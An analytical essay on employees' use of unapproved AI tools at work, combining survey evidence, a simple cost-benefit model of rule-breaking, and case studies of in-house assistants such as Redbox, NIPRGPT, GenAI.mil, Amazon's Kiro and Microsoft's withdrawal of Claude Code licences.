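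Other features were missing because they weren't ready. Microsoft (2025) brought Copilot Chat to its basic government service in June 2025 without agents. In August, Carlson (2025) announced a Pentagon version, also without agents, in *New AI capabilities available for Government environments*. The version Jones announced in December was only just getting the ability to work with uploaded files. It still lacked a code interpreter, which lets an assistant write and run a program to analyse data, and a research agent that compiles reports with sources.

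Microsoft could add the unfinished features later without making the service less secure. Web search is a harder problem because restricting it is part of what makes the approved tool safer. An employer that turns it on to compete with public chatbots accepts some of the risk the approved tool was supposed to remove.

An approved tool can also fall behind because it lacks what a person's existing tool remembers about them, even if its memory feature is turned on. *Context Collapse* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 professionals in the United States and Canada who used AI frequently. One, a physician, had pasted hundreds of pages of personal writing into ChatGPT's long-term memory. When a department wanted answers for an Instagram profile, ChatGPT wrote them in the physician's style, and they needed hardly any changes. A new account from an employer would have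 none of that writing, however good its model was.

### Narrow tools and filters

Some employers buy a tool that does one job. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a Project NANDA report, describes a corporate lawyer whose firm spent $50,000 on contract-analysis software, but who kept going back to ChatGPT, at $20 a month, for drafting. She said the specialised tool produced "rigid summaries" with few options, whereas she could keep directing ChatGPT until she had what she needed. She also found ChatGPT's output noticeably better, although the specialised tool's supplier claimed to use the same underlying technology.

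If the supplier was right, a newer model would not have solved her problem. The difference presumably came from what the supplier had built around the model, such as hidden instructions and a fixed answer format.

The price comparison overstates the case against the software. The $50,000 would pay for about 208 years of a $20 monthly subscription, but an entire firm may have been using the software. It was also designed to analyse contracts, so it isn't surprising that it was worse at drafting. It may have been good value for analysing contracts and still have left her needing a chatbot for everything else.

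Challapally and colleagues found that 60% of organisations had investigated custom or task-specific AI tools but only 5% had successfully implemented one. For general-purpose models, the figures were 80% and 40%. They counted a task-specific tool as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. They gave no such definition for general-purpose models, so the contrast may partly reflect a stricter standard for task-specific tools. They described the figures as only "directionally accurate".

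There is much less public evidence about filters in approved tools that block legitimate work. Over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, also occurs in public chatbots, so it creates a capability gap only if the approved tool refuses more often than the alternative.

The closest documented complaint comes from the Department of War, which in a January 2026 memo called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. In this case the AI companies set the restrictions, and the organisation approving the tool wants fewer of them. But the memo gives no example of a model refusing a request, so it is evidence of a dispute about terms of use, not of a filter blocking anyone's work.

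### Why people say they use outside tools

People who use unapproved AI tools often say the tools are faster. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) cites a survey by Ricoh, which sells office technology. Forty-five per cent of workers said they used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% said they did so because approved tools created extra work and friction. The article calls speed the most common reason even though 53% is the higher figure, so the two percentages may describe different groups, such as all workers and only those who use unapproved tools. The reasons also overlap, because a tool that creates extra work is slower.

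The Cybernews survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy asked more than 1,000 American employees about their approved tools. Fifty-two per cent said their employer provided some, and 33% said those tools fully met their needs. The article doesn't make clear whether the 33% is a share of everyone surveyed or only of those with approved tools. Among people with approved tools, the share who were fully satisfied is nearly two-thirds on the first reading and one-third on the second.

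Challapally and colleagues asked people why they preferred general chatbots to the tools integrated into their company's systems. People repeatedly said that the chatbot gave better answers, that its interface was familiar, and that they trusted it more. A better model might improve the approved tool's answers, but it wouldn't make the tool familiar. The researchers also asked executives and users to rate the obstacles to wider use of company AI, and unwillingness to adopt new tools rated higher than concerns about output quality.

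All of this evidence relies on people's explanations of their own behaviour. Someone who has broken a company rule may find it easier to blame the approved tool than to admit using ChatGPT out of habit. The complaints are plausible, especially where the missing features are documented, but surveys like these probably overstate how much unapproved use would disappear if the approved tool improved.

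### When the approved tool is better

General chatbots also have a serious weakness in that they know little about the user's work. Moss and colleagues found that this commonly frustrated users. A radiologist who asked Gemini about a middle-aged man sometimes got suggestions about diseases of children or of the uterus, and had to correct it before it gave a reasonable list of possible diagnoses.

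An employer can supply some of the missing information by connecting the approved tool to internal documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. A personal chatbot can't search those documents, and the employer may forbid staff to upload them.

A pharmacist in the study by Moss and colleagues reviewed requests for insurance to cover drugs. An in-house system found the files for each case, highlighted the relevant information and filled in forms according to the insurer's guidelines. The pharmacist said it would "save me time from having to look through all those documents". A more capable model would have been little help with this without access to the files. But the pharmacist also described using Copilot to rewrite the reasons for a refusal in simple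 language or translate them into Spanish, so the in-house system did not remove the need for a general assistant.

An approved tool has an advantage if staff can use it with confidential information. A biologist whose company had its own version of ChatGPT said that staff were "free to type in whatever we want". Other people in the study held information back from AI tools because of privacy concerns, which can make the answers worse. On the Pentagon's own platform, staff can use agents with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. If an employee follows the rules and removes every name and figure before using a public chatbot, the approved tool may give her better answers even with an older model.

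Microsoft makes this argument for Copilot, which can draw on a user's emails, files and meetings. Microsoft is selling the product, but heavy use of Copilot in Teams, where it already has the meeting transcript, gives the claim some support.

The lawyer who preferred ChatGPT liked it for first drafts, but complained that it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected. For high-stakes contracts, she wanted a system that "accumulates knowledge and improves over time".

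Building such a system takes more than collecting documents. Moss and colleagues describe "context rot", in which a tool keeps using stored information that has become outdated or irrelevant. ChatGPT kept recommending one laboratory technique to the biologist, apparently because the biologist had once called it a good choice for a particular experiment. They also describe "context collapse", in which a tool mixes up information from different settings, which would be dangerous for a lawyer with two clients whose contracts look alike.

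Adding more documents can make these problems worse, since models are more likely to miss information in the middle of a long text. Keeping only the newest version doesn't always help, because a programmer maintaining an old system may need the old manual. Someone who pastes a document into a personal chatbot knows which version she chose, but with an assistant that searches ten years of shared folders, she may have to check which version it used.

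## Why users bear the cost of the safer tool

An employee who uses a slower or less capable AI tool because it is safer spends more of her own time on the work. If her choice prevents a leak, most of the benefit goes to her employer and to the customers whose data stay private, and she will probably never find out that it did. It can therefore make sense for her to use the riskier tool even when the risk to other people outweighs the time she saves.

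### A decision rule

Suppose that she considers only her own interests. She uses the unapproved tool when

*V* > *q* × *F*,

where *V* is the value to her of the time it saves, *q* is the chance that her employer catches her, and *F* is what the penalty would cost her.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst values her time at $45 an hour, and an unapproved chatbot would save her 20 minutes on a report, worth $15. She has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 penalty, so her expected penalty is $5 and she gains $10 on average by breaking the rule. But the upload also has a 1-in-20,000 chance of costing her employer $670,000, an expected loss of $33.50. Leaving the penalty aside, that is $18.50 more than the upload saves.

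At $45 an hour, $5 is worth just under seven minutes of the analyst's time, and $33.50 is worth just under 45. If the chatbot saves her less than seven minutes, she obeys the rule. If it saves between seven and 45 minutes, she breaks the rule even though the time saved is worth less than the risk. If it saves more than 45 minutes, the time is worth more than the risk, and a sensible employer would look for a way to approve the chatbot.

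The example treats the saved time as hers. If she spends it on more work, much of the $15 goes to her employer, who also bears the risk, although she may still get credit for finishing early.

### What the $670,000 measures

The $670,000 is the difference between two averages in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI, and $4.07 million at those with little or none. For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2024 and February 2025.

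That figure doesn't measure how likely a breach is, because every organisation in the study had one. It may not measure what shadow AI costs either, because an organisation that has lost track of its employees' AI tools probably has other weaknesses. IBM found a much larger gap, $1.57 million, between organisations with severe shortages of security staff and those with mild shortages or none.

IBM also reports that breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about $200,000 more than the average for all breaches. If the analyst's upload only adds $200,000 to the cost of a breach, the expected loss at 1 in 20,000 is $10. That is less than her time is worth, so breaking the rule would be the right choice overall. If the upload causes the breach, her employer loses the full $4.63 million, and the expected loss is about $230. The larger figure seems more appropriate for a document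 that leaks because someone uploaded it.

The 1-in-20,000 chance is made up, and there seems to be no published estimate to replace it. At that rate, an organisation with Netskope's average of 223 sensitive-data incidents a month would suffer a loss about once every seven and a half years. The estimate isn't absurd, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The risk may be growing. In the following year's study, the average breach cost $4.99 million (IBM, 2026), and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled, to 43%. Companies looking harder for shadow AI could explain some of that increase.

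IBM counts what a breach costs the organisation, such as investigations, fines and lost business, but not the fraud or distress suffered by the people whose data leaked. In the 2025 study, 65% of shadow AI breaches involved customers' personal data, compared with 53% of all breaches. Customers may also pay higher prices, since 45% of the breached organisations said they would raise them as a result.

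### Rejecting advice for good reasons

The idea that people ignore security rules for good reasons is older than chatbots. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that security experts treat users' time as free. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that a piece of advice is worth following only if

cost of following it < Δ*p* × *H*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and *H* is the harm to a victim. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, even perfect advice is worth less than one second of each user's time per day.

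Herley applied this test to real advice. He estimated that phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, cost Americans $60 million a year. Spread over 180 million people online, that was 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Learning to spot a fake web address takes longer than that. Banks also refunded most victims, so many users had even less to gain. Herley also found no evidence that a browser warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved anybody from harm.

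Herley calculated this from published estimates and did not observe users making decisions. He concluded that users understand the risks better than experts do, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that almost nobody had data on how often attacks succeed. Users may have been lucky, or may not have known the odds.

Herley's users were mostly protecting themselves. An employee with a customer database is protecting other people, so she has even less reason to make the effort. That strengthens his explanation of why people ignore the rules but weakens his defence of ignoring them. One employee's upload can also expose thousands of people, so the average harm per user may be much higher than 33 cents.

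Herley's warning about worst cases does apply to AI tools. Security staff tend to describe what happens to a victim, but users experience the average outcome, which is usually no harm. An employer that tells its staff a breach costs $5 million is warning them about something most of them will never see, however many documents they upload.

### The compliance budget

The decision rule covers one upload at a time, but an employee has many other security rules to follow. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on what they expected to gain or lose themselves, and on what they thought the organisation would gain or lose. The paper proposes that each person has a limited budget for compliance and complies less once security measures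 have used it up.

*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the burden accumulates across tasks and that the burden people perceive matters more than the one an outsider would measure. If that is right, staff may ignore a reasonable rule about chatbots because passwords and encryption have already used up their patience. An employer could then improve compliance with its AI policy by dropping an unrelated rule that does little good.

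Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest such a mechanism but not to measure anyone's budget. *Comply or die is dead* reports that later interviews with 126 employees also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

### How people justify breaking the rules

Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization*, borrowed a theory from criminology about the excuses that let people break rules without feeling guilty. An employee might say that the policy was unclear (denial of responsibility), that nobody got hurt (denial of injury), that she had no other way to meet the deadline (defence of necessity), or that she does enough good work to have earned a shortcut (metaphor of the ledger).

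In one study, employees read hypothetical scenarios in which a character broke a security policy, and said how likely they would be to do the same. Their willingness to accept excuses for breaking the policy helped explain their answers, in a model that also included fear of punishment. People may act differently at work than they say they would in a scenario, and the study predates generative AI.

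Many employees accept similar excuses in surveys about AI. BlackFog, which sells data security software, surveyed 2,000 employees of larger British and American companies. IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without the IT department's oversight if the company offered no approved option. Sixty per cent agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Many of these people would save their own time while leaving most of the risk to the company.

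### How often employers catch people

The example gave the analyst a 1-in-1,000 chance of a penalty, which may sound too low. PagerDuty's *Shadow AI Report* (2026) presents a survey of office workers outside IT at large companies in four countries. Of those who had ever used AI for work, 66% had used it when they believed company policy forbade it. Of these rule-breakers, 53% had received informal feedback or guidance as a result, and 48% had faced formal consequences, such as a warning.

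Udinmwen reported the 66% as secret use, but much of it evidently did not stay secret. Clearly, more than a few people are caught at some point.

The chance of a penalty from any one upload can still be tiny. If each upload has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to one, someone who makes 650 uploads in a year, or about three every working day, has a 48% chance of at least one penalty. An employee deciding whether to paste in one more document may consider only the risk from that upload.

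The size of the penalty in the example is probably more questionable than its likelihood. A first warning costs most people much less than $5,000, and some don't expect even a warning. In BlackFog's survey, 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" as long as the work was done on time. However, PagerDuty surveyed people who had jobs, so it would have missed anyone who lost theirs over AI and had not found another.

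### Monitoring and reputation

Because employers can monitor managed accounts, some people have a reason to avoid them even when they work as well as their own. The decision rule then becomes

*V* + *M* > *q* × *F*,

where *M* is what it is worth to the employee to keep her prompts from her employer.

Suppose the analyst's employer improves its approved tool until it takes her only five extra minutes, worth $3.75. That is less than the $5 expected penalty, so she should switch. But if she would also pay $2 to stop her manager seeing that she needs help with basic statistics, the approved tool costs her $5.75 in total, and she stays with her personal account.

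Monitoring can therefore push people toward or away from the approved tool. Watching the network for uploads to outside tools raises *q* and makes those tools less attractive, while logging the approved tool raises *M* and has the same effect on it. An employer could log the approved tool but limit who may read the logs, though it would have to persuade staff that managers can't see them.

Some people have reasons to keep their AI use private. In a survey described in BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*, 45% of workers had used AI without telling a manager, and 30% hid their use because they feared losing their jobs. People also feared being seen as lazy, less competent, or cheating.

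People also hide their use of AI when their employer hasn't banned it. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 professionals in December 2024 and January 2025. All of them used generative AI at work at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that explicitly banned it. A trainee solicitor kept quiet because older colleagues looked down on AI. A cybersecurity engineer didn't want to admit to using it while her employer's policies were still in draft, although she thought everyone used it.

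Some people hid their AI use more for what they gained than out of fear. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet and didn't tell her, because "she thought I was a genius". Others removed the signs of AI from their work because they considered them poor writing, and saw their ability to do so as proof of expertise. Some people didn't mention AI but weren't trying to hide it. A software engineer said that nobody at his company cared how the work got done.

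These interviews covered what people tell their colleagues, and someone can hide AI use from colleagues while using an approved account. Nobody in this research compared the same approved tool with and without logging, so the size of *M* is unknown. It probably varies a lot and matters most for people whose reputation depends on seeming not to need help.

### Senior staff

The people who use unapproved AI tools may include those who write the rules. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* describes a TrustedTech survey in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of other employees. Decision-makers were also more likely to believe that their organisation monitored AI use. The article suggests that some avoid approved tools for that reason, but they may just know more about what their organisation monitors.

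In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives thought that speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. A report from Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, gives the same two percentages, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders rather than staff in general, so it seems more likely that its report borrowed the figures than that its survey produced the same ones independently.

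The decision rule could explain this. An executive who values her time at $200 an hour gains $67 by saving 20 minutes. If the chance of a penalty is 1 in 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed $67,000 to deter her, and the people who would have to impose it may report to her. Her documents are also likely to be more sensitive than the analyst's, which increases the company's expected loss.

Senior staff may also simply use more AI of every kind. In TrustedTech's survey, 78% of decision-makers felt confident using AI in their role, compared with 43% of other employees. Some may have the authority to approve a tool for themselves, so it can be unclear whether the tools they use count as unapproved. The pattern is also not universal. In IBM's survey, young workers were the most inclined to use only personal AI apps.

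### Would training or stricter penalties help?

Training should help people who break the rules by accident. In TrustedTech's survey, 14% of employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them. But most respondents said they already understood the security and privacy risks. Decision-makers were more likely than other employees to have had structured training, and they used shadow AI about twice as much. Their training may have covered how to use AI rather than which tools to avoid, so this doesn't mean it backfired.

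Explaining the risks can still help. The decision rule assumes that the employee cares nothing about her employer or its customers, but the people Beautement and colleagues interviewed did consider the organisation's costs and benefits. If the analyst gives the expected loss of $33.50 30% of the weight she gives her own money, it adds $10.05 to the $5 expected penalty. The total of $15.05 is barely enough for her to follow the rule. Training could change her decision by making the loss seem more real, especially if it describes a case in which identifiable people were harmed. It would have less effect on the executive, who has $67 at stake.

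Penalties seem to deter some people. Nearly a third of the employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would keep using AI even if it were against the rules and they could be disciplined, which suggests that many of the others would at least hesitate. PagerDuty's figures show that discipline and rule-breaking are both common, but they don't show how much more rule-breaking there would be without discipline.

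Increasing the penalty may achieve less than the formula implies. *The Nexus Between Sanctions and Neutralization in Information Security* reports a survey of 246 British employees about removable devices and unsafe links. Excuses weakened the effect of sanctions on the employees' intention to comply. Someone who believes the deadline left her no choice may not expect to be punished, or may think the punishment is meant for other people.

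Employers are also limited in the penalties they can impose. In the analyst's case, the employer would have to triple the penalty to more than $15,000, which for most people means the threat of dismissal. Dismissal may not stand up in court without a clear rule and proof of serious harm, as Ms Wu's reinstatement by a Beijing court shows. Tripling the chance of a penalty would have the same effect in theory, but requires more surveillance. The employer could instead improve the approved tool until it takes her less than seven extra minutes, or block the unapproved one.

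Harsh penalties also make people less willing to report their mistakes. An employee who realises she has pasted the wrong file into a chatbot can tell the security team while there may still be time to get it deleted, but she is much less likely to do so if she expects to lose her job.

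## In-house assistants in governments and technology companies

An organisation can build its own AI assistant and hope staff prefer it to outside tools, rather than threaten those who use them. The British government and the US Air Force both built general-purpose chatbots, then closed them at the end of 2025 and moved staff to commercial products. Amazon kept promoting its own coding tool but eventually let engineers use the rival tools they had asked for. Microsoft, by contrast, gave thousands of staff a rival's coding tool and then withdrew most of the licences.

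### Redbox and DBT Assist

The Incubator for AI, a team inside the British government, built a chatbot for civil servants called Redbox. According to *Redbox*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, civil servants previously had no language model they could use with documents marked "official sensitive", and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. Redbox let them choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through a single government account.

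Redbox's developers added as little as possible to the models, because detailed built-in instructions helped with some tasks but led to confusing answers in others. Redbox couldn't search the web or read images, and it replied only in text. Some people used the chat but not the document features, and the developers worried that these users expected Redbox to work like a search engine.

About 2,000 people were using Redbox in February 2025, and around 150 more joined each week. By the time it closed, more than 6,000 people had used it, exchanging 1.3 million messages in 150,000 chats. The average of about 25 chats per person suggests that most people used it only occasionally, although some had joined shortly before it closed.

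The Incubator announced Redbox's closure on 23 October 2025, according to its *Insights* page. By then Copilot and Gemini were widely available in government, and the team wanted to work on projects that helped the public more directly. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports a letter in which the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, listed Redbox among several closed pilots. He said some were "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms".

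So one approved tool replaced another. Departments had needed Redbox while they had no Copilot or ChatGPT licences, and that need had passed. It is less clear which tool civil servants preferred. The government was evaluating Redbox and Copilot together in 2025, but it attributed the closure to availability and priorities, not users' choices.

One department, the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), kept its own version of Redbox. According to *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), DBT got a copy running within a month in 2024 and then changed it so much that the old name became misleading. In the renamed version, DBT Assist, staff now choose a tool for a particular job instead of starting with a blank chat. One tool checks draft submissions to ministers and another finds information about companies in internal databases. A third, for planning trade negotiations,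 was still in development.

A policy adviser called the submissions checker "an independent pair of eyes" and said it saved time by catching problems before a document came back for correction. The developers chose that quotation and give no figures for how many people use the tools. Still, the department has kept DBT Assist through a reorganisation and a change of name, according to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*.

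Like the contract-analysis software that didn't replace ChatGPT for a lawyer's drafting, DBT Assist isn't designed to be a general assistant. This makes it easier for the department to offer something commercial chatbots lack, but it also means DBT Assist can't do much to replace them for ordinary emails and brainstorming.

### NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil

In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, the US military's unclassified network. Leaders wanted a secure chatbot to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

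The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) never expected its chatbot, NIPRGPT, to last. In AFRL's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, the laboratory's chief information officer called it a "critical bridge" while commercial tools went through security checks. Five months later, in DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot*, AFRL's AI lead, Amanda Bullock, hoped commercial tools would "vastly surpass" it. When enthusiastic users asked her team for better features, the team told them they needed a commercial product.

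More than 80,000 Air Force and Space Force personnel tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the end. The Air Force had built NIPRGPT to reduce risk, but the Army, which had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, blocked the tool from its networks in April 2025 because of concerns about cybersecurity and data governance.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil for its entire workforce on 9 December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, describes the platform as secure enough for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The Air Force then brought NIPRGPT's closure forward to 31 December.

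Users of NIPRGPT, the Air Force's generative AI platform, had three weeks to move off it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that they would lose their chat histories and that their files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force provided no export tool, and its data and AI office acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need". People who have just lost their history in one approved tool have less reason to build it up again in the next.

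Six months later, the Pentagon took a similar approach to closing GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. CDAO (2026) announced that the tool would close on 26 June, the day a beta version of its search became available in GenAI.mil, with the full version to follow later in the summer.

Early reactions to GenAI.mil varied widely. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, a senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had provided, if not the best. A defence official said people were "furious" because it could do less than NIPRGPT. Earlier military tools let people search documents they had chosen, whereas Gemini also drew on stored web pages unless the user turned this off. Government users of Copilot had the opposite problem, since their web search was off by default. The two officials may both have been right, because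 the first was judging the model's writing and the second the product built around it.

Some troops told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had previously used only public chatbots for administrative work. One of them, an infantry corporal, used GenAI.mil to help write standard operating procedures for his company. It is most important for a safer tool to reach people like these, and the earlier military chatbots had not reached them. The Pentagon advertised GenAI.mil much more heavily than those chatbots, with posters and a pop-up message on government computers. The campaign put off some people, including a senior enlisted leader in the Air Force who decided not to use the platform until he got specific instructions on what it was for.

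### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported in June 2026 that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch. The figures from CDAO, from an Air Force spokesperson, and from officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* and by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, give a different picture:

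| Date | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 80,000 | Users of generative AI in the department |
| December 2025 | 700,000 | Everyone who had ever used NIPRGPT |
| February 2026 | 1.1 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| June 2026 | 1.6 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil |
| September 2026 | 500,000 | People who seem to use it almost every day |

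The 1.5 million figure was probably the number of people who had ever logged in. The 80,000 figure was out of date by the time GenAI.mil launched, and possibly by early 2025, since it matches the number who tried NIPRGPT in its first three months. The number of people who had ever used each platform rose from 700,000 to 1.7 million, a factor of about 2.4, not 19.

Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports an even higher figure from a top Pentagon official. That figure can't be right if only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, unless the official was counting something like visits.

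More than a million people tried GenAI.mil in its first eight weeks, after the defence secretary told everyone to use it, but only about 600,000 more tried it in the next 33 weeks. The half a million near-daily users are more impressive, because people are less likely to keep using a tool every day just to follow an order.

The official totals alone don't show how many people switched from NIPRGPT to the new platform, which is also an approved tool. The department has about three million personnel, so the 700,000 and the 1.7 million could be entirely different people, though that is very unlikely.

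### Amazon's Kiro

In November 2025, Amazon's leaders urged engineers to use Kiro, the company's coding agent, which uses a language model to write and edit software. They said they would continue to support existing tools but did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools", according to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.

By February 2026, about 1,500 Amazon employees had used an internal forum to endorse formal adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. Amazon said it had not explicitly banned Claude Code. But TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) explains that teams needed formal approval before using outside tools on production code, the code that runs live products.

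The policy was especially awkward for staff who sold Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. One employee predicted that customers would ask why they should trust a tool that Amazon had not approved for its own engineers.

Amazon relented in May 2026 and made Claude Code available to staff. It said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would follow a week later and that both would run on Bedrock. A spokesperson said that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers used it, up from about 70% who had used it at least once in January.

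Neither percentage shows which tool engineers preferred. Someone who tries Kiro once at her manager's suggestion counts toward the 70%, and someone who uses it every day may do so because the alternative requires approval. The 1,500 endorsements don't reliably measure preference either, since people who are happy with Kiro have little reason to join a discussion asking for something else.

Kiro's share of use several months after the change would be much better evidence, because engineers would have had a real choice by then. Amazon has at least softened its official position. In October, Terkowitz (2026) announced a revised guideline for software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, under which the outcome matters more than the choice of tools.

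### Microsoft's withdrawal of Claude Code

Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding agent, Copilot CLI, competes with Claude Code. In December 2025 Microsoft nevertheless gave thousands of its employees access to Claude Code and encouraged even designers and project managers with no programming experience to try it.

Microsoft staff preferred Claude Code to the company's own Copilot CLI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. In spring 2026 Microsoft decided to cancel most of its Claude Code licences and move people to Copilot CLI. The division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams, among other products, was due to stop using Claude Code by late June.

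Rajesh Jha, the head of the division, told staff that the company could work directly with GitHub to adapt Copilot CLI to Microsoft's code and security requirements. Other sources pointed to the savings, since Microsoft's financial year ended on 30 June. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) also treats the cancellations as a sign that having employees use as much AI as possible has become expensive.

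The tools seem to have been useful. Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company was introducing both Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise. The increase lasted throughout the four-month study.

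Savelieva warns that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. The 24% measures the effect of adopting a coding agent, not the difference between the two products. If engineers get most of the benefit from either one, Microsoft may have lost little by moving them to Copilot CLI, despite their complaints.

Savelieva also found that people mainly started using the tools through people they knew. An employer may therefore win more users for its own assistant by having a few respected engineers use it than by sending everyone a memo. Unapproved tools could spread in the same way.

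Microsoft continued its cuts, and Meta made similar ones. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* cites a report in The Information that Microsoft had cut its planned spending on Anthropic's technology by a third, from $1 billion a year. The number of Claude Code users at Meta had fallen from about 60,000 to 30,000. *Meta et Microsoft limitent l'utilisation par leurs employés de l'IA « Claude » d'Anthropic*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, attributes both companies' restrictions to pressure to control costs.

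The fall at Meta shows that an employer can quickly reduce the use of a popular tool it pays for, but not that 30,000 people came to prefer Meta's own tool. Some may have switched to it, while others may have gone back to working without an agent or paid for their own subscriptions.

### Same models, different tools

All these in-house assistants could use models from the companies they were competing with. Redbox offered GPT, Claude and Gemini, and NIPRGPT reportedly used customised versions of Gemini and Claude. Kiro runs on Claude models, and Microsoft's engineers can still choose Anthropic's models in Copilot CLI.

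Amazon's engineers were therefore asking for different software around the model rather than a better model. In a coding agent, this software finds the relevant files, gives them to the model, runs the commands the model proposes and returns any errors so that it can try again. Two products that do this differently can produce very different results with the same model. Kiro may not have offered every Claude version as soon as Anthropic released it, but adding new versions sooner would not have given it Claude Code's software.

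An organisation can buy access to a good model fairly easily, but then has to keep improving everything around it. The Incubator for AI worked quickly, typically releasing a new version of Redbox more than once a week. But it was building features for a few thousand civil servants that Microsoft and Google could build once and sell to millions of people. Some AI companies made a similar argument against NIPRGPT, saying that the Air Force was wasting time and money. These companies had products to sell, but AFRL's own AI lead largely agreed with them.

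Building software that depends on internal knowledge seems a better use of a government's developers than building another general chatbot, provided that staff can get a good general assistant elsewhere. Few commercial suppliers would want to build a checker for submissions to British ministers, for example, and a department that builds one doesn't have to match the latest features of ChatGPT.

### Security and commercial motives

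Amazon had legitimate security concerns, since a coding agent can see proprietary code and may come across customer data. But it was already selling Claude Code through Bedrock while restricting its own engineers' use of the tool. It eventually met the engineers' demands by running Claude Code on Bedrock, which it could presumably have done earlier.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Amazon barred other tools for a commercial reason, which was to improve Kiro. Amazon's statement to engineers in the November memo that it used their feedback to improve its products supports this. That is a reasonable aim, because engineers who rely on their own company's product will find many of its faults before customers do. But it isn't a reason to think that Claude Code was unsafe, and staff who suspect that a security rule exists to promote a product may take the next security rule less seriously.

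In June 2026 Microsoft restricted its employees' use of a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Unlike the licence cancellations, this restriction arose from concerns about data retention. According to *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026), Anthropic's rules required it to keep data for at least 30 days, and for up to two years if it had flagged the content. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a temporary ban and says Microsoft feared that sensitive information would be exposed in Anthropic's systems.

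One way to separate the motives is to ask whether the employer would have made the same rule if it didn't own the tool it was promoting. Any company with confidential code might object to a supplier keeping that code for two years. It seems less likely that Microsoft would have moved its engineers to Copilot CLI if another company had owned GitHub, since the engineers liked it less than Claude Code and it lacked some of Claude Code's features.

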